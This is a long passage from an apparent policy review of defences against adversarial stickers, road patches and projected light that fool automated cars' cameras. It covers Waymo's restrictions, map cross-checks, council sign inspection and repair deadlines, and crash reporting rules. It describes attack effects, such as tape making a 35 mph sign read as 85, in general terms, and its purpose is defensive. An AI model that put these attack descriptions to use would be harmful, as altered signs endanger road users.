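errors and leaves 8.6. If a road crew had removed the marking on the third day instead, only 3 would have remained. A closure protects one company's passengers and the people around its cars, and only until the cars that it doesn't control come past.

Closing a road to automation also moves cars onto other roads. A robotaxi that has to stay off freeways drives on surface streets, which have far more signs for an attacker to alter. The restriction then reduces exposure to patches on fast roads but increases exposure to hidden stop signs.

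### Lower speeds and divided roads

A restriction can also reduce the harm from an error that nobody corrects. A moving car's energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, where $m$ is its mass and $v$ its speed, so going from 65 to 45 mph changes it by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{45}{65}\right)^2 \approx 0.48.$$

A car travelling at 45 mph hits a fixed object with about half the energy it would have at 65 mph. The lower speed helps more if there is time to brake. Suppose something blocks the lane 100 metres ahead, the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, and the car then slows at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. From 45 mph the car stops after 79 metres. From 65 mph it travels 73 metres before the brakes come on, and it hits the obstacle at about 48 mph.

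The Mach-E in the Philadelphia crash was traveling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so it had about 2.6 times the kinetic energy it would have had at the limit. NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the car's collision warning and automatic braking would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. It called the hands-on mode's 113 mph maximum clearly excessive and asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that include top speeds based on what the whole system can handle.

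The benefit of a speed cap depends on what the car does when it reaches the cap. If the automation keeps driving at 45 mph in 65 mph traffic, the car becomes a hazard to the drivers behind. If the automation switches off above 45 mph, the driver steers by hand at 65, and a road patch can no longer affect the car's steering. This second kind of cap reduces exposure, and the energy calculation doesn't apply to it.

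A barrier between the two directions of traffic limits what a drifting car can hit and makes the crash milder, but doesn't prevent it. A car that drifts sideways at 1.5 metres per second while doing 65 mph is travelling at about 3 degrees to the road, so it will mostly scrape along the barrier. On an undivided road, the same drift can put the car in front of oncoming traffic, where the two vehicles' speeds add together.

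### How fast Waymo narrowed its ODD, and whether it helped

Most of the recent evidence on restrictions comes from robotaxis, because one company can change the ODD of its whole fleet at once and has to tell regulators why. Waymo did this several times in 2026. Its recall filings on flooded roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and freeway roadworks (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) give exact dates. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) cover the autumn changes. The table adds an earlier case from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, in which Waymo changed the software.

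| Incident | What came next | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car drives on into flood water, 20 April 2026 | Waymo excludes times and places with a raised flood risk | Same day | NHTSA |
| Seven cars enter closed freeway lanes, 18 May 2026 | Waymo restricts freeway driving | 1 day | NHTSA |
| Three cars enter a closed part of Route 101, 5 November 2026 | Waymo narrows its ODD to reduce encounters with closures | 1 day | Potter, Infobae |
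| The same incident | California bars driverless Waymo cars from all its freeways | 6 days | Potter |
| A car passes a school bus before its stop arm retracts, 22 September 2025 | Waymo releases corrected software | 44 days | NHTSA |

Waymo restricted freeway driving within a day or so of the May incidents, but it did not begin installing new software until four weeks later. It began sending cars back onto freeways on 25 June.

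Some of the restrictions didn't hold. Waymo applied the flood limits to all 3,791 affected cars on 20 April, using weather controls and map changes, but it paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The freeway record is worse. Infobae counts 11 cars that drove into closed freeway lanes after 1 October, more than three months after the new software. Three of them did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo had narrowed its ODD to avoid exactly that. (If all three drove into the same closure, this was really one failure.)

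The difference seems to be that Waymo needs only a map of freeways to keep a car off them, whereas to keep a car away from closed lanes, it has to learn of each closure beforehand or the car has to recognise the closure on arrival. In April six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into roadworks, even though the work had been planned and information about it existed beforehand. The ban that the DMV imposed on 11 November uses the simpler category, all freeways, and stays until Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five cities and regions where it offered them. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company was still working on a remedy when it filed another recall on 19 November.

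Software fixes don't always work either. Most of the school bus violations that led NHTSA to open a new inquiry in November 2026 happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

Restricting where automation runs helps against an altered sign or marking only after somebody has found it. Once the company knows the location, it can mark it on a map and its fleet can avoid it the same day. An unreported alteration is like an unannounced road closure, except that road crews put out cones so that drivers will see the closure, while an attacker wants the alteration to go unnoticed.

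California's 2026 rules could help get driverless cars away from an altered sign sooner. Local emergency officials can now send companies an electronic boundary around an area, and the companies must direct their driverless cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message. These boundaries are meant for active emergencies, such as a fire, and it is unclear whether an official could use one for a tampered stop sign. The rules don't cover privately owned cars with Level 2 systems.

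### Checking the camera against a map

A sticker can't change a stored map of the road. The supplier's map for Ford's hands-free system already includes road geometry and traffic signs. To use such a map as a cross-check, a car works out its position, looks up which signs and lane shapes to expect ahead, and compares them with what the camera detects. The maker has to decide beforehand what the car does when the map and the camera disagree.

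How a car combines its map and camera determines which attacks on stop signs work. If the car stops when either one shows a sign, hiding a mapped stop sign fails, but a false sign still works. If it stops only when both agree, a poster of a stop sign fails, but hiding a real sign works, and the car also ignores new signs not yet on the map. The maker could vary the rule by road. Stopping on either signal suits a town street, where a needless stop does little harm. Requiring agreement is safer on a motorway, where no stop sign belongs.

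Speed limits are harder, because temporary signs are often right when the map is wrong. At the site of the Philadelphia crash, Ford's map had a limit of 55 mph, but the roadwork signs set it at 45. Ford's rule of preferring the camera would have produced the correct limit there, but it fails at an altered sign. Taking the lower of the two limits would also have given 45 mph in Philadelphia, and it would have defeated the mirror trick that made a 30 km/h sign read as 80. However, an attacker could still slow cars with a false 5 km/h sign, and drivers would lose patience on roads where the authority had raised the limit but the map was out of date.

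Combining a camera with a map improves the accuracy of speed limits less than it might seem to, because the system must choose between the two when they disagree. Suppose the camera gets 4 per cent of speed limits wrong, the map gets 3 per cent wrong, and the errors are independent. Both are wrong at about one sign in 800, so a system that always picked the right source would be almost perfect. But the two disagree at about 7 per cent of signs, and a system that always prefers the camera is right 96 per cent of the time, no better than the camera alone. Such a system gives no protection at an altered sign that the camera misreads every time.

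Records from the Ford cars can't show how often the real system is right. NTSB found that none of the car's recorders stored the speed limit the system had detected, or whether the function that follows that limit was on. Investigators had to infer from the car's speed that the function was off. If an altered speed sign misled one of these cars, its data would not show this.

Maps also go out of date. Suppose 5 per cent of signs change each year. If the mapmaker surveys every road once a year, an average of 2.5 per cent of the map's signs are wrong. Surveying four times a year cuts that to about 0.6 per cent but takes four times as much driving. Even then, if attackers have altered one sign in a million, the car comes across about 6,000 outdated map entries for every altered sign. These rates are invented, but altered signs are surely much rarer than outdated map entries, so almost every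 mismatch will be a false alarm for an attack. A car that treated each one as an emergency would be unusable. A mismatch could still be worth reporting to the road authority, which would want to know about a missing sign whatever the cause.

Frequent surveys won't keep up with roadworks, which can move lanes overnight. Infobae says this is a particular problem for Level 4 cars, which compare the road with a map made in advance. Waymo's June remedy included better ways to identify planned roadworks in advance, but crews also close lanes without notice.

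Errors in a car's estimated position matter much more for lanes than for signs. Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by a few metres. This hardly matters when a car approaches a stop sign, because at 35 mph it covers 5 metres in a third of a second. But on a highway, a car leaves its lane after drifting about 0.74 metres, so satellite positioning alone isn't accurate enough to show whether it is still in the lane. Robotaxis locate themselves more precisely by matching lidar measurements to a detailed map, but few private cars have lidar.

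A road patch creates a false bend, which a car might detect by comparing the lane's shape with a map, without knowing its position to the centimetre. A car that leaves a highway lane in 0.9 seconds at 65 mph, with its sideways speed rising steadily, is following a curve with a radius of about 465 metres, which can't be real where the map shows a straight road. The driver can't take over in time, so the car itself would have to follow the map's course while it slowed down and sounded a warning. In roadworks with shifted lanes, however, that course could lead into the barriers. There is no known published test of this check against a dirty road patch on a production car.

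### Markings that lie inside the ODD

Sato and colleagues designed their malicious road patch to work in the normal conditions for lane centring: a road with lane lines, light traffic and a car travelling at the speed limit. The patch has lane lines on it, so a system that checks for visible lines on both sides still detects them. The researchers checked the documentation for popular production systems, including Tesla's and General Motors', and found none that listed roads with such patches as a condition the system cannot handle, so a car crossing one was still within the makers' stated limits.

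That survey of manuals dates from 2020, and a manufacturer could add a line excluding dirty patches at any time. Doing so would shift blame more than it would reduce the risk. Drivers can't tell a malicious patch from an ordinary repair, and the car could enforce the limit only with software that recognises adversarial patches. If that software were reliable, the car would already have the robust perception that interim measures are meant to substitute for. Excluding every road with a repair patch might be enforceable, but it would rule out much of the road network.

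A car can fail to read an altered stop sign even when every condition in its operational design domain (ODD) holds, for example on a clear afternoon, on a mapped street and at a legal speed.

Attackers may be able to fake the conditions that an ODD requires. Tencent's stickers fooled a Tesla on a road without lane lines, and Sato and colleagues count such roads as outside the domain lane centring is designed for. But if a car relies on its camera to detect lane lines, false lines can pass the check, and lane centring may run where the maker never meant it to. A map of which roads have marked lanes would prevent this.

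The best argument for ODD limits against unreported markings is that they reduce risk even when nobody has identified the marking. Restricting automation to low speeds, divided roads or highways without junctions reduces the harm from any perception error, whether an attacker, a faded line or glare caused it. But these limits can't identify the one dangerous road among thousands that look the same.

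### What restrictions cost

Restrictions take away some of what people bought or came to rely on. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeway access in California could change robotaxi routes and make rides longer and more expensive than those with Uber or Lyft.

Limits on automation can also reduce safety. According to Potter, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over comparable distances. If that holds for the trips in question, a passenger who switches to a human-driven car faces five to six times the risk of an injury crash. But the figure is the company's own and averages over all its driverless miles, so it doesn't establish whether its cars were safer on freeways with roadworks. The safety argument against limits is weaker still for private cars, because Level 2 systems have no proven safety benefit.

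A robotaxi that stops at the edge of its ODD can become an obstacle. CBS News reports that robotaxis shut down during a power outage in San Francisco, and that traffic was disrupted during the city's Fourth of July fireworks. Infobae notes that NHTSA's open reviews of Waymo include unexpected blockages of public roads. California now requires companies to report when their vehicles become immobilised, which should eventually show how often this happens.

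Stopping by default also gives attackers an easier target. Making a car run a stop sign requires a pattern that fools a particular model, but covering the sign with a bin bag is enough to create a mismatch between map and camera. If every mismatch halted the car, anyone could block a street this way, and a false report of a tampered sign could keep a whole fleet off it. Some people already obstruct robotaxis on purpose.

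An attacker gains much less if the car responds more mildly. Where the map has a stop sign and the camera finds none, the car can make an ordinary stop and then drive on, which delays it by a few seconds. A remote worker can probably still read the sign in the camera image, but the car has to flag the mismatch first, and on fast roads there may be no time for that. Infobae notes that remote help isn't always enough when conditions change suddenly at high speed. A car that halts in a freeway lane to wait for help is in more danger than one that slows down and keeps to the lane on its map.

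## Road authority records on finding and repairing altered signs and markings

Closing a road to automated driving leaves the altered sign in place for all other cars. The road operator is responsible for removing it, and highway authorities in the United States and Britain publish the rules their crews follow. Crews often have only hours to replace a stop sign once someone reports it down. Most of the delay comes before the report, since an inspector may pass along a quiet road once a year, checking for signs that people can't read.

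### How authorities keep track of signs

A road authority needs a record of its signs before it can notice that one has changed. *Maintenance of Signs and Sign Supports* (McGee, 2010), a guide for local crews written for the US Federal Highway Administration, recommends a database that lists each sign's identification number, location, type, reflective material, installation date and condition at the last inspection. With this list, a crew can tell that a stop sign is missing or that an extra one has appeared. The recommended entries don't include a photograph, so the list is little help in spotting a new sticker on an existing sign.

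Hampshire County Council's *Highway Safety Inspection Manual* (2024), which covers a county in southern England, requires monthly inspections of the most important roads, quarterly inspections of distributor roads, yearly inspections of local roads and inspections every two years of short dead ends. North Yorkshire Council's *Highway safety inspection manual* (2023) sets a similar schedule, with yearly inspections of roads that serve only a few properties.

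On driven inspections in Hampshire, one person drives at a guide speed of 25 mph while another looks for defects. At that speed, the car reaches a sign 50 metres ahead in about four and a half seconds, and the observer is also checking for potholes, blocked drains and dangerous trees. The council wants inspections done in good visibility and, wherever possible, not after dark.

Night checks are more common in the United States, where road agencies must have a method for keeping signs above a minimum retroreflectivity, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Sign Retroreflectivity*. Retroreflectivity is how strongly a sign reflects headlight beams back towards the driver. McGee says a crew can check it with a meter, which cost about $10,000 when he wrote, by comparing the sign with a test panel, or by having a trained inspector judge it by eye at night. On a stop sign, the white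 letters must return at least three times as much light as the red background.

A night inspection also gives a crew its best chance of noticing a retroreflective patch, which works only in headlights. But the US rule just requires agencies to use some method of maintaining their signs, and they can comply by replacing signs at a set age without inspecting them at night.

Between inspections, authorities depend on other people to notice faulty signs. McGee advises agencies to train all their staff to watch for them, arrange for police patrols to report them, and print a phone number on the label on the back of each sign. In *Damaging or removing 20mph signs could cost you*, Wrexham Council in Wales asks anyone who sees a defaced sign to email its location.

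American agencies tend to set repair deadlines by the type of sign, while English councils tend to set them by the risk an inspector sees on site. The table compares McGee's advice and the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Highway Maintenance Manual* (2020) with the rules of three English councils. The third council's rules come from Lancashire County Council's *Response time categories in detail* (2026).

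| Source | What decides the deadline | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| McGee | Type of sign | Hours for stop, yield, one-way and no-entry signs; 3 days for warning signs; about 7 working days for direction signs |
| Wisconsin Department of Transportation | Type of sign | Temporary repair of a stop or yield sign at once, at any hour; permanent repair within 10 working days |
| North Yorkshire Council | Risk score | 2 hours, 24 hours, 1 week, 1 month or 3 months |
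| Hampshire County Council | Risk score | 2 hours, 24 hours, 14 days or 2 months |
| Lancashire County Council | Risk category | 4 hours, or 2, 5 or 20 working days |

### Which alterations count as a defect

Wisconsin has the strictest of these rules. The state treats a fallen stop or yield sign as life-threatening, and crews must put it back up even on a holiday, using a temporary support if necessary. Each county must keep six spare stop signs in each of two sizes. Crews could use these spares to replace a stickered stop sign the same night, but the rule applies only to signs reported down, and a stickered sign is still up and legible.

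Hampshire's inspectors record a missing, illegible or obscured sign as a safety defect only if it is a stop or give-way sign or is otherwise critical to safety. They log lesser problems as "service issues", which have no formal deadline. These always include offensive graffiti and defects in road markings other than give-way, stop and no-entry markings, so the worn lane lines that lane centring depends on can go unrepaired indefinitely. North Yorkshire's inspectors act on a faded marking once 30 per cent of it has gone. The Texas transport department's *Sign Maintenance* asks for damaged signs to be replaced as soon as practicable "if their effectiveness is impaired". A few stickers may impair a sign for a vehicle's camera but not for a human driver.

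In North Yorkshire, an inspector rates a defect's impact and probability from 1 to 5 each, and the product of the two sets the repair deadline. A score of 25 means repair within 2 hours, 15 to 20 within 24 hours, 10 to 12 within a week, 5 to 9 within a month, and anything lower within three months. An inspector who considers only human drivers might rate a stickered stop sign 2 for both impact and probability, which would give the crew three months. An inspector who knows that some cars will fail to stop there might rate it 5 for impact and 3 for probability, which would give the crew 24 hours.

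Both sets of scores are invented, but either could happen because the council expects its officers to use their own judgement. Telling inspectors to treat any sticker on a stop, give-way or speed limit sign as a defect to be repaired within 24 hours would take one line in a manual. The cost depends on how many signs people deface.

### How many signs people damage in a year

*Designing an Efficient Nighttime Sign Inspection Procedure to Ensure Motorist Safety* (Rasdorf, Hummer and colleagues, 2006) is the most careful count of sign damage, though it is old. Research assistants rode with North Carolina's sign crews at night, noted the signs that the crews rejected, and returned the next day to measure them and record their age. The researchers estimated that 2.37 per cent of signs suffer damage each year. People alone irreparably damage 1.3 per cent, natural causes account for 0.9 per cent,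 and a combination of the two accounts for the rest. The usual causes were paintballs, bullets, eggs and tree sap.

A second estimate, based on the state's spending, was higher. Crews replaced 4.7 per cent of all signs each year because of damage. About half of those were vandalised signs that crews replaced outside the night inspections, so they learned about many damaged signs without waiting for an inspector.

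Iowa State University's *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?* (2019) gives a much higher figure for Iowa, one sign in ten vandalised each year, and puts the national cost at about $414 million a year. Its definition of vandalism includes theft, bending and knocking signs over, and the leaflet gives no counting method. An authority with 100,000 signs would have about 1,300 irreparably damaged by people each year at the North Carolina rate and 10,000 vandalised at the Iowa rate.

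An adversarial sticker would be one of those thousands. A crew that replaces every defaced sign would remove it without having to recognise the attack. But inspectors are used to seeing marked signs and leaving the milder cases for later.

Rasdorf and colleagues also tested how well inspectors judged a defect they were looking for. On signs with the cheapest reflective sheeting, inspectors' decisions matched the proposed federal minimum for 74 per cent of red signs and 51 per cent of yellow ones. Accuracy ranged from 54 to 83 per cent across the state's divisions. Inspectors seldom rejected a good sign but left many dim ones standing. They were evidently working to a laxer standard than the proposed one, so part of the problem was their instructions, which would cost little to change.

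In a simulation of sign management, spending 10 per cent more halved the number of signs below the reflectivity standard in the long run. The same may not hold for signs altered with stickers.

### The 20 mph signs in Wales

On 17 September 2023, the default speed limit on most residential streets in Wales fell from 30 to 20 mph. More than 469,000 people signed a petition against the change, and some opponents vandalised the signs, often by spraying black paint over the figures. This has the same effect on a car's camera as a hiding attack, but no computer is needed to design it.

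Owen and Thomas (2024) found in *Increase in vandalism towards speed limit signs* that the five councils of the Gwent area had recorded at least 145 incidents since September, compared with 101 in the previous five years. Even if the newer count covers six months, the monthly rate rose about fourteenfold. Some of that rise may come from the number of new signs and the attention they attracted.

The totals are also less precise than they look. Newport could not give a count, and the figures for the other four councils add up to 140. Most of the earlier incidents were in Caerphilly, where the Caerphilly Observer counts 88 in the five years before the change and at least 53 in the five months after.

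Repairs were cheap. Caerphilly spent £4,525 on its 53 signs, or about £85 each. Blaenau Gwent spent £66 on ten, which suggests that it mostly cleaned them. Corfield (2024) reports in *Vandals attack more than 150 20mph speed limit signs in Wales* that one sign in Carmarthenshire had been snapped in half, which costs more to repair. The Welsh Government's £34 million grant for new signs also covered the expected repairs, so these councils had money set aside, which an authority facing an unexpected attack might lack.

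None of these counts includes repair times, which the exposure estimate needs. Flintshire County Council told ITV News' *Conwy* (2023) that it replaced or corrected damaged signs "immediately". In nearby Llanrhos, Conwy Council cleaned a pair of defaced signs, and vandals painted them again the same week. According to GB News' *Drivers demand urgent law changes*, some residents later pledged to paint signs faster than the council could replace them.

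Quick repair gives only limited protection against a vandal who keeps returning. If a crew takes three days to clean a sign and the vandal defaces it again seven days after each cleaning, the sign is unreadable 30 per cent of the time.

Gwent Police recorded two incidents in the period when the councils counted 145, so police records would have missed almost all of this. The damage was also very uneven, with few if any damaged signs in Gwynedd and Anglesey, according to ITV News. An authority that plans its inspections around an average year will be badly short of crews when something like this begins.

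The Welsh case is a fair test of how councils handle vandalism that anyone can see. Residents notice a speed sign with no number on it, but they would have far less reason to report a 20 sign that looks normal to them but that a car misreads as 80.

### How long an alteration stays in place

In the formula for uncorrected errors, road crews control $T$, the number of days that a marking stays in place. Suppose inspectors visit a road every $I$ days, always spot the marking, and a crew removes it $R$ days later. If somebody places the marking at a random time, the next inspection is on average half an interval away, so

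$$T = \frac{I}{2} + R.$$

If 5,000 vehicles pass an altered marking each day, 10 per cent of them rely on the vulnerable function and 5 per cent of those misread the marking, it causes 25 misreadings a day. With $R$ at 3 days, the marking stays for 185.5 days under yearly inspection and causes about 4,640 misreadings. Under monthly inspection, it stays for 18 days and causes 450. All four inputs, including $R$, are illustrative.

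Inspectors don't spot everything. If each visit finds the marking with probability $q$, the first visit comes after half an interval on average, and each miss adds a whole one. The expected number of misses is $(1-q)/q$, so

$$T = I\left(\frac{1}{q} - \frac{1}{2}\right) + R.$$

| Inspection interval | Days in place if $q = 1$ | Misreadings if $q = 1$ | Misreadings if $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
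| 30 days | 18 | 450 | 1,200 |
| 91 days | 48.5 | 1,210 | 3,490 |
| 365 days | 185.5 | 4,640 | 13,760 |
| 730 days | 368 | 9,200 | 27,450 |

If a monthly inspection finds only one altered marking in ten, a marking stays in place for 288 days on average, longer than it would with a yearly inspection that never misses. Inspecting more often is therefore a poor substitute for training inspectors in what to look for.

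These figures are for misreadings before any driver steps in. If drivers correct 90 per cent of them in time, 464 remain uncorrected with yearly inspection and 45 with monthly inspection.

The figure for yearly inspection probably overstates the danger on real roads, because authorities inspect quiet roads less often. A local road with 500 vehicles a day and a yearly inspection has about 464 misreadings, almost the same as the busy road with a monthly inspection. However, an attacker who alters a marking just after an inspection can leave it in place for the full interval plus the repair time, which doubles the figure for yearly inspection to about 9,200.

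Faster repair prevents few misreadings when detection is slow. Cutting the repair time $R$ from three days to one prevents 50 misreadings whatever the inspection interval, which is about 1 per cent of the total under yearly inspection and 11 per cent under monthly. But a long repair delay can add many more. If a Hampshire inspector gave the marking the two-month deadline and the crew used all of it, the total under monthly inspection would rise from 450 to about 1,900. If a resident reports the marking on the first day and a crew repairs it three days later, the total is about 100, however rarely inspectors pass.

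### Alterations that inspectors can't find or can't remove

A report from the public only helps if the inspector who follows it up can see something wrong. Hampshire has a code, "No defect found", for reports with no visible cause. If a driver complains that their car ignored a stop sign, an inspector who finds a readable sign with an old sticker on it could reasonably close the case.

Legitimate repairs make altered signs harder to spot. McGee tells crews how to repair a bullet hole in a sign by cutting a piece of reflective sheeting slightly larger than the hole and pressing it over the damage. An inspector may therefore take a neat patch on a stop sign for a colleague's repair. A patch made from different sheeting than the rest of the sign may stand out at night, which is another reason to inspect signs after dark.

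Road patches that imitate dirty repairs have the same advantage on a larger scale. Inspectors in both English counties check the surface for potholes from about 40 millimetres deep, and a printed or painted patch has no depth. They could check the works records to see whether anyone had ordered a repair there, but only if something prompted them to. Hampshire's inspectors photograph defects but not sound road on scheduled inspections, so there may be no earlier picture to compare.

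Projected light leaves nothing to repair. Cao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* that maintenance staff can spot and remove stickers, whereas an attacker can switch off a projector, laser or infrared lamp and leave no evidence. People can't see infrared, though many cameras can. Cao and colleagues mention barriers that make a sign harder to illuminate from the roadside, but a road authority couldn't put them up at every sign. They propose software that restores the image of the sign before the car's model processes it, which would be the carmaker's responsibility.

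Divided ownership slows the response even when someone has found the alteration. When asked how many signs the 20 mph change would involve, the Welsh Government (2023) replied that each highway authority held its own figure. In another reply, it counted 180 replaced signs on trunk roads and referred the question about county roads to local authorities (Welsh Government, 2023). In Texas, the state and each city divide maintenance by agreement. Wisconsin's counties repair signs on state highways but order most replacements through the state's regional offices. A carmaker that noticed an altered sign would first have to work out which authority to tell. A false sign on a private fence may belong to no road authority, and a crew may need the owner's permission to take it down.

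When a driver hits a sign and leaves, Wisconsin usually can't recover the cost, so the money comes out of its routine maintenance budget. The same would presumably happen if an unknown attacker altered a sign.

### Cameras on council vehicles and reports from cars

An authority could shorten the interval $I$ without hiring inspectors by putting cameras on vehicles that already travel its roads, such as refuse lorries. Software would compare each new image of a sign or stretch of road with the last one and report any changes. It wouldn't have to recognise an attack, because a new patch on a stop sign with no matching work order is reason enough to send someone. In the example above, if a lorry passes once a week and the software catches every change, the marking stays for 6.5 days and causes about 160 misreadings.

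Software that catches every change would also flag shadows, dirt and wet tarmac, so the authority would have to accept either many wasted visits or some missed alterations. Cameras that run only in daytime would not record retroreflective patches reflecting headlights at night.

Cars with a stored map could do the same job while driving by reporting signs that don't match it, but it is hard to tell an altered sign from ordinary reading errors. Suppose 1 per cent of the 5,000 vehicles passing each day, or 50 cars, send such reports, and they misread an ordinary sign 4 per cent of the time. The carmaker then expects two mismatches a day at an ordinary sign. If an alteration fools 5 per cent of the cars that would otherwise read the sign correctly, the carmaker expects about 4.4.

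After three days the maker has 13 reports where it expected 6. Chance alone would produce that many at nearly one sign in a hundred, so a maker watching 100,000 signs would get hundreds of false alarms. After a week it has 31 reports where it expected 14, which chance would produce at only about six signs in 100,000. If detecting the marking takes a week and removing it takes three days, there are 250 misreadings, fewer than with monthly inspection even if inspectors never missed anything.

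Detection could be much quicker if an alteration fools one model of car completely and leaves the others alone, as two of the stickers did in the rooftop tests. The maker of that model would see every one of its cars miss a stop sign that they had all read the day before. A pool of reports from several makers would be better still, because disagreement between brands at one sign is a strong hint that the sign is still there and something is wrong with its surface. (If every car stops reading a sign at once, the likeliest explanation is that someone has knocked it down.)

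Carmakers can report suspected sign defects only if their cars record the signs they detect, which the crashed BlueCruise cars did not do for speed limits. Somebody at the road authority must also receive each report and act on it. A report marked "possible sign defect" could go into the system that already takes residents' complaints. Lancashire's deadlines for urgent repairs start when a member of the public reports the defect, provided the report meets the council's criteria. The council could decide to treat carmakers' reports the same way.

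Cars can't easily use a map of signs to report a dirty road patch. Several cars swerving at the same spot would be a clue, but it would come only after several drivers had been frightened or harmed.

### Tougher signs and clearer lines

Crews can often clean spray paint off a sign, but many cleaners damage the reflective sheeting, so the sign has to be replaced. Manufacturers sell clear overlays that resist paint and cleaners better, though they don't stop anyone from applying a sticker. McGee says that the available approaches work "to varying degrees" and recommends a combination where vandalism keeps recurring. He gives no figures for how much faster or cheaper they make cleaning.

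Bolts with heads that shear off, or nuts that need an unusual tool, make it harder to steal a sign or swap it for an altered one. Crews can check the dated label on the back against the inventory to help confirm that the sign is the one the authority put up. Neither measure prevents most of the attacks that researchers have tested, which alter only the sign's face or don't touch the sign at all.

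Cao and colleagues also mention proposals to fit signs with radio units that transmit the sign's meaning to passing cars. A sticker would not affect the radio message, but every sign and car would need the hardware, and they cite that cost as an obstacle to wide use. Installation would take decades, which is too long for an interim measure, and an attacker might also learn to imitate the transmitter.

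Lane lines are easier to improve because crews repaint them anyway. The part on automated vehicles in the current US manual on traffic signs and markings advises agencies to make freeway lane lines at least six inches wide. Wider, fresher lines should help cameras in rain or low sun, and they help drivers too.

Clear lines help mainly against plain stickers, since a computed patch can fool lane centring even on a well-marked road. An authority could therefore start with roads whose lines are missing or badly worn, where a crude attack is easiest. Hampshire has no deadline for repairing such lines.

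## Incident reports, official guidance and law

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly traced a crash on a public road to an adversarial sticker, patch or poster that fooled a car's software, although vandals deface signs by the hundred and some people deliberately obstruct driverless cars. The lack of known cases is only limited reassurance, because crash reports would often leave out such a cause.

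### What has happened on real roads

The documented markings designed to fool cars seem to be the work of researchers. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov et al., 2021), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), described attacks on vehicle AI as still confined to theory and controlled experiments. In one experiment it cites, researchers used only black tape to slightly lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read the limit as 85 mph and sped up.

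A vandal with a roll of tape could do the same without knowing that cars read signs, so ordinary vandalism has probably misled some cars already, though this would be hard to prove. The Welsh councils counted damaged signs and repair bills, not the limits that passing cars displayed, and no known crash record lists a car's misreading of a defaced sign as a cause.

Misreadings of ordinary objects are easier to document, because drivers film them. In 2021 a Tesla owner, Jordan Nelson, posted a video in which the car's software repeatedly mistook a yellow moon for an amber traffic light and slowed down. In 2020 Burger King built an advertisement around a Tesla reading one of its restaurant signs as a stop sign. These cases resemble appearing attacks without an attacker. They involve old software and no known injuries, but unlike tests with printed posters, they happened to ordinary owners in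 ordinary traffic.

### Cones, eggs and slashed tyres

People who want to interfere with a driverless car seldom need to fool it. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who pulls up in front of Waymo cars, boxes them in with traffic cones and throws eggs at them. He did this seven times in October alone, costing Waymo about $2,000 in total. His own car belongs to a company that supplies Lyft drivers, so he may resent a competitor, but his motive is unconfirmed. Protesters elsewhere have immobilised the cars by placing a cone on the bonnet, where it blocks the cameras. Others have set Waymo cars on fire, slashed their tyres or sprayed them with graffiti.

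Some people are willing to tamper with robotaxis and their surroundings, but this is weaker evidence that anyone will use an adversarial marking. Someone who wants to stop a robotaxi can use a cone, which the car recognises correctly, and someone who wants to cause a crash can pull down a stop sign, which also endangers human drivers. An adversarial sticker is the better tool mainly for someone who wants to harm automated cars in particular without being noticed, and nobody is known to have tried that outside research.

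### Whether a crash report would show the marking

In the United States, manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes involving driving automation under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order covers crashes in which a Level 2 or higher system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. It does not cover cars whose only automation is displaying the speed limit on the dashboard.

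Companies must report a crash of a Level 2 car only if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit, or an air bag goes off. Until June 2025, they also had to report crashes that left a car needing a tow. Consumer Reports criticised the change in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*.

Minor crashes from appearing attacks would often go unreported. If a Level 2 car brakes for a false stop sign and the car behind hits it, the maker doesn't have to report the crash if no air bag opens and nobody goes to hospital, even if both cars are towed. The rules for robotaxis are stricter, but they also leave out crashes in which another car hits a robotaxi from behind, if the damage is under about $1,000 and nobody is hurt.

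Even when a crash qualifies for reporting, the form may have no field for an altered sign or marking. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the fields used before June 2025. The options for describing the road included lane markings that were "missing, degraded, or otherwise altered", which would have covered both a malicious road patch and ordinary wear. Signs had no equivalent option. NHTSA has since removed fields that it considers not critical to safety, according to the Federal Register, and the lane-marking option may have been one of them.

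A company could therefore describe an altered sign only in the written narrative, if it knew of one. Companies can ask to keep parts of the narrative confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain (ODD). In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential, and objects that the duty to report starts only when a company receives notice of a crash. Ford collected data from its BlueCruise cars to evaluate the system, but not to detect crashes, so it learned late of both fatal collisions.

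The order defines notice broadly enough to include unverified allegations. If a driver claimed that a stickered sign had caused a serious crash, the maker would have to report the crash even if it had not verified the claim. But the video survey suggests that few drivers would spot the alteration and make such a claim.

Someone would also have to inspect the sign. The crash-report manual of the Utah Highway Safety Office (2021) has entries for the traffic control device at the scene, the road and the posted speed. An officer can use them to record a stop sign, but will record a sticker on it only if they notice it and think it matters. NHTSA can send its own investigators, and its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) gives prompt follow-up as one reason for collecting reports within five days, but a false sign on a poster could be gone by then.

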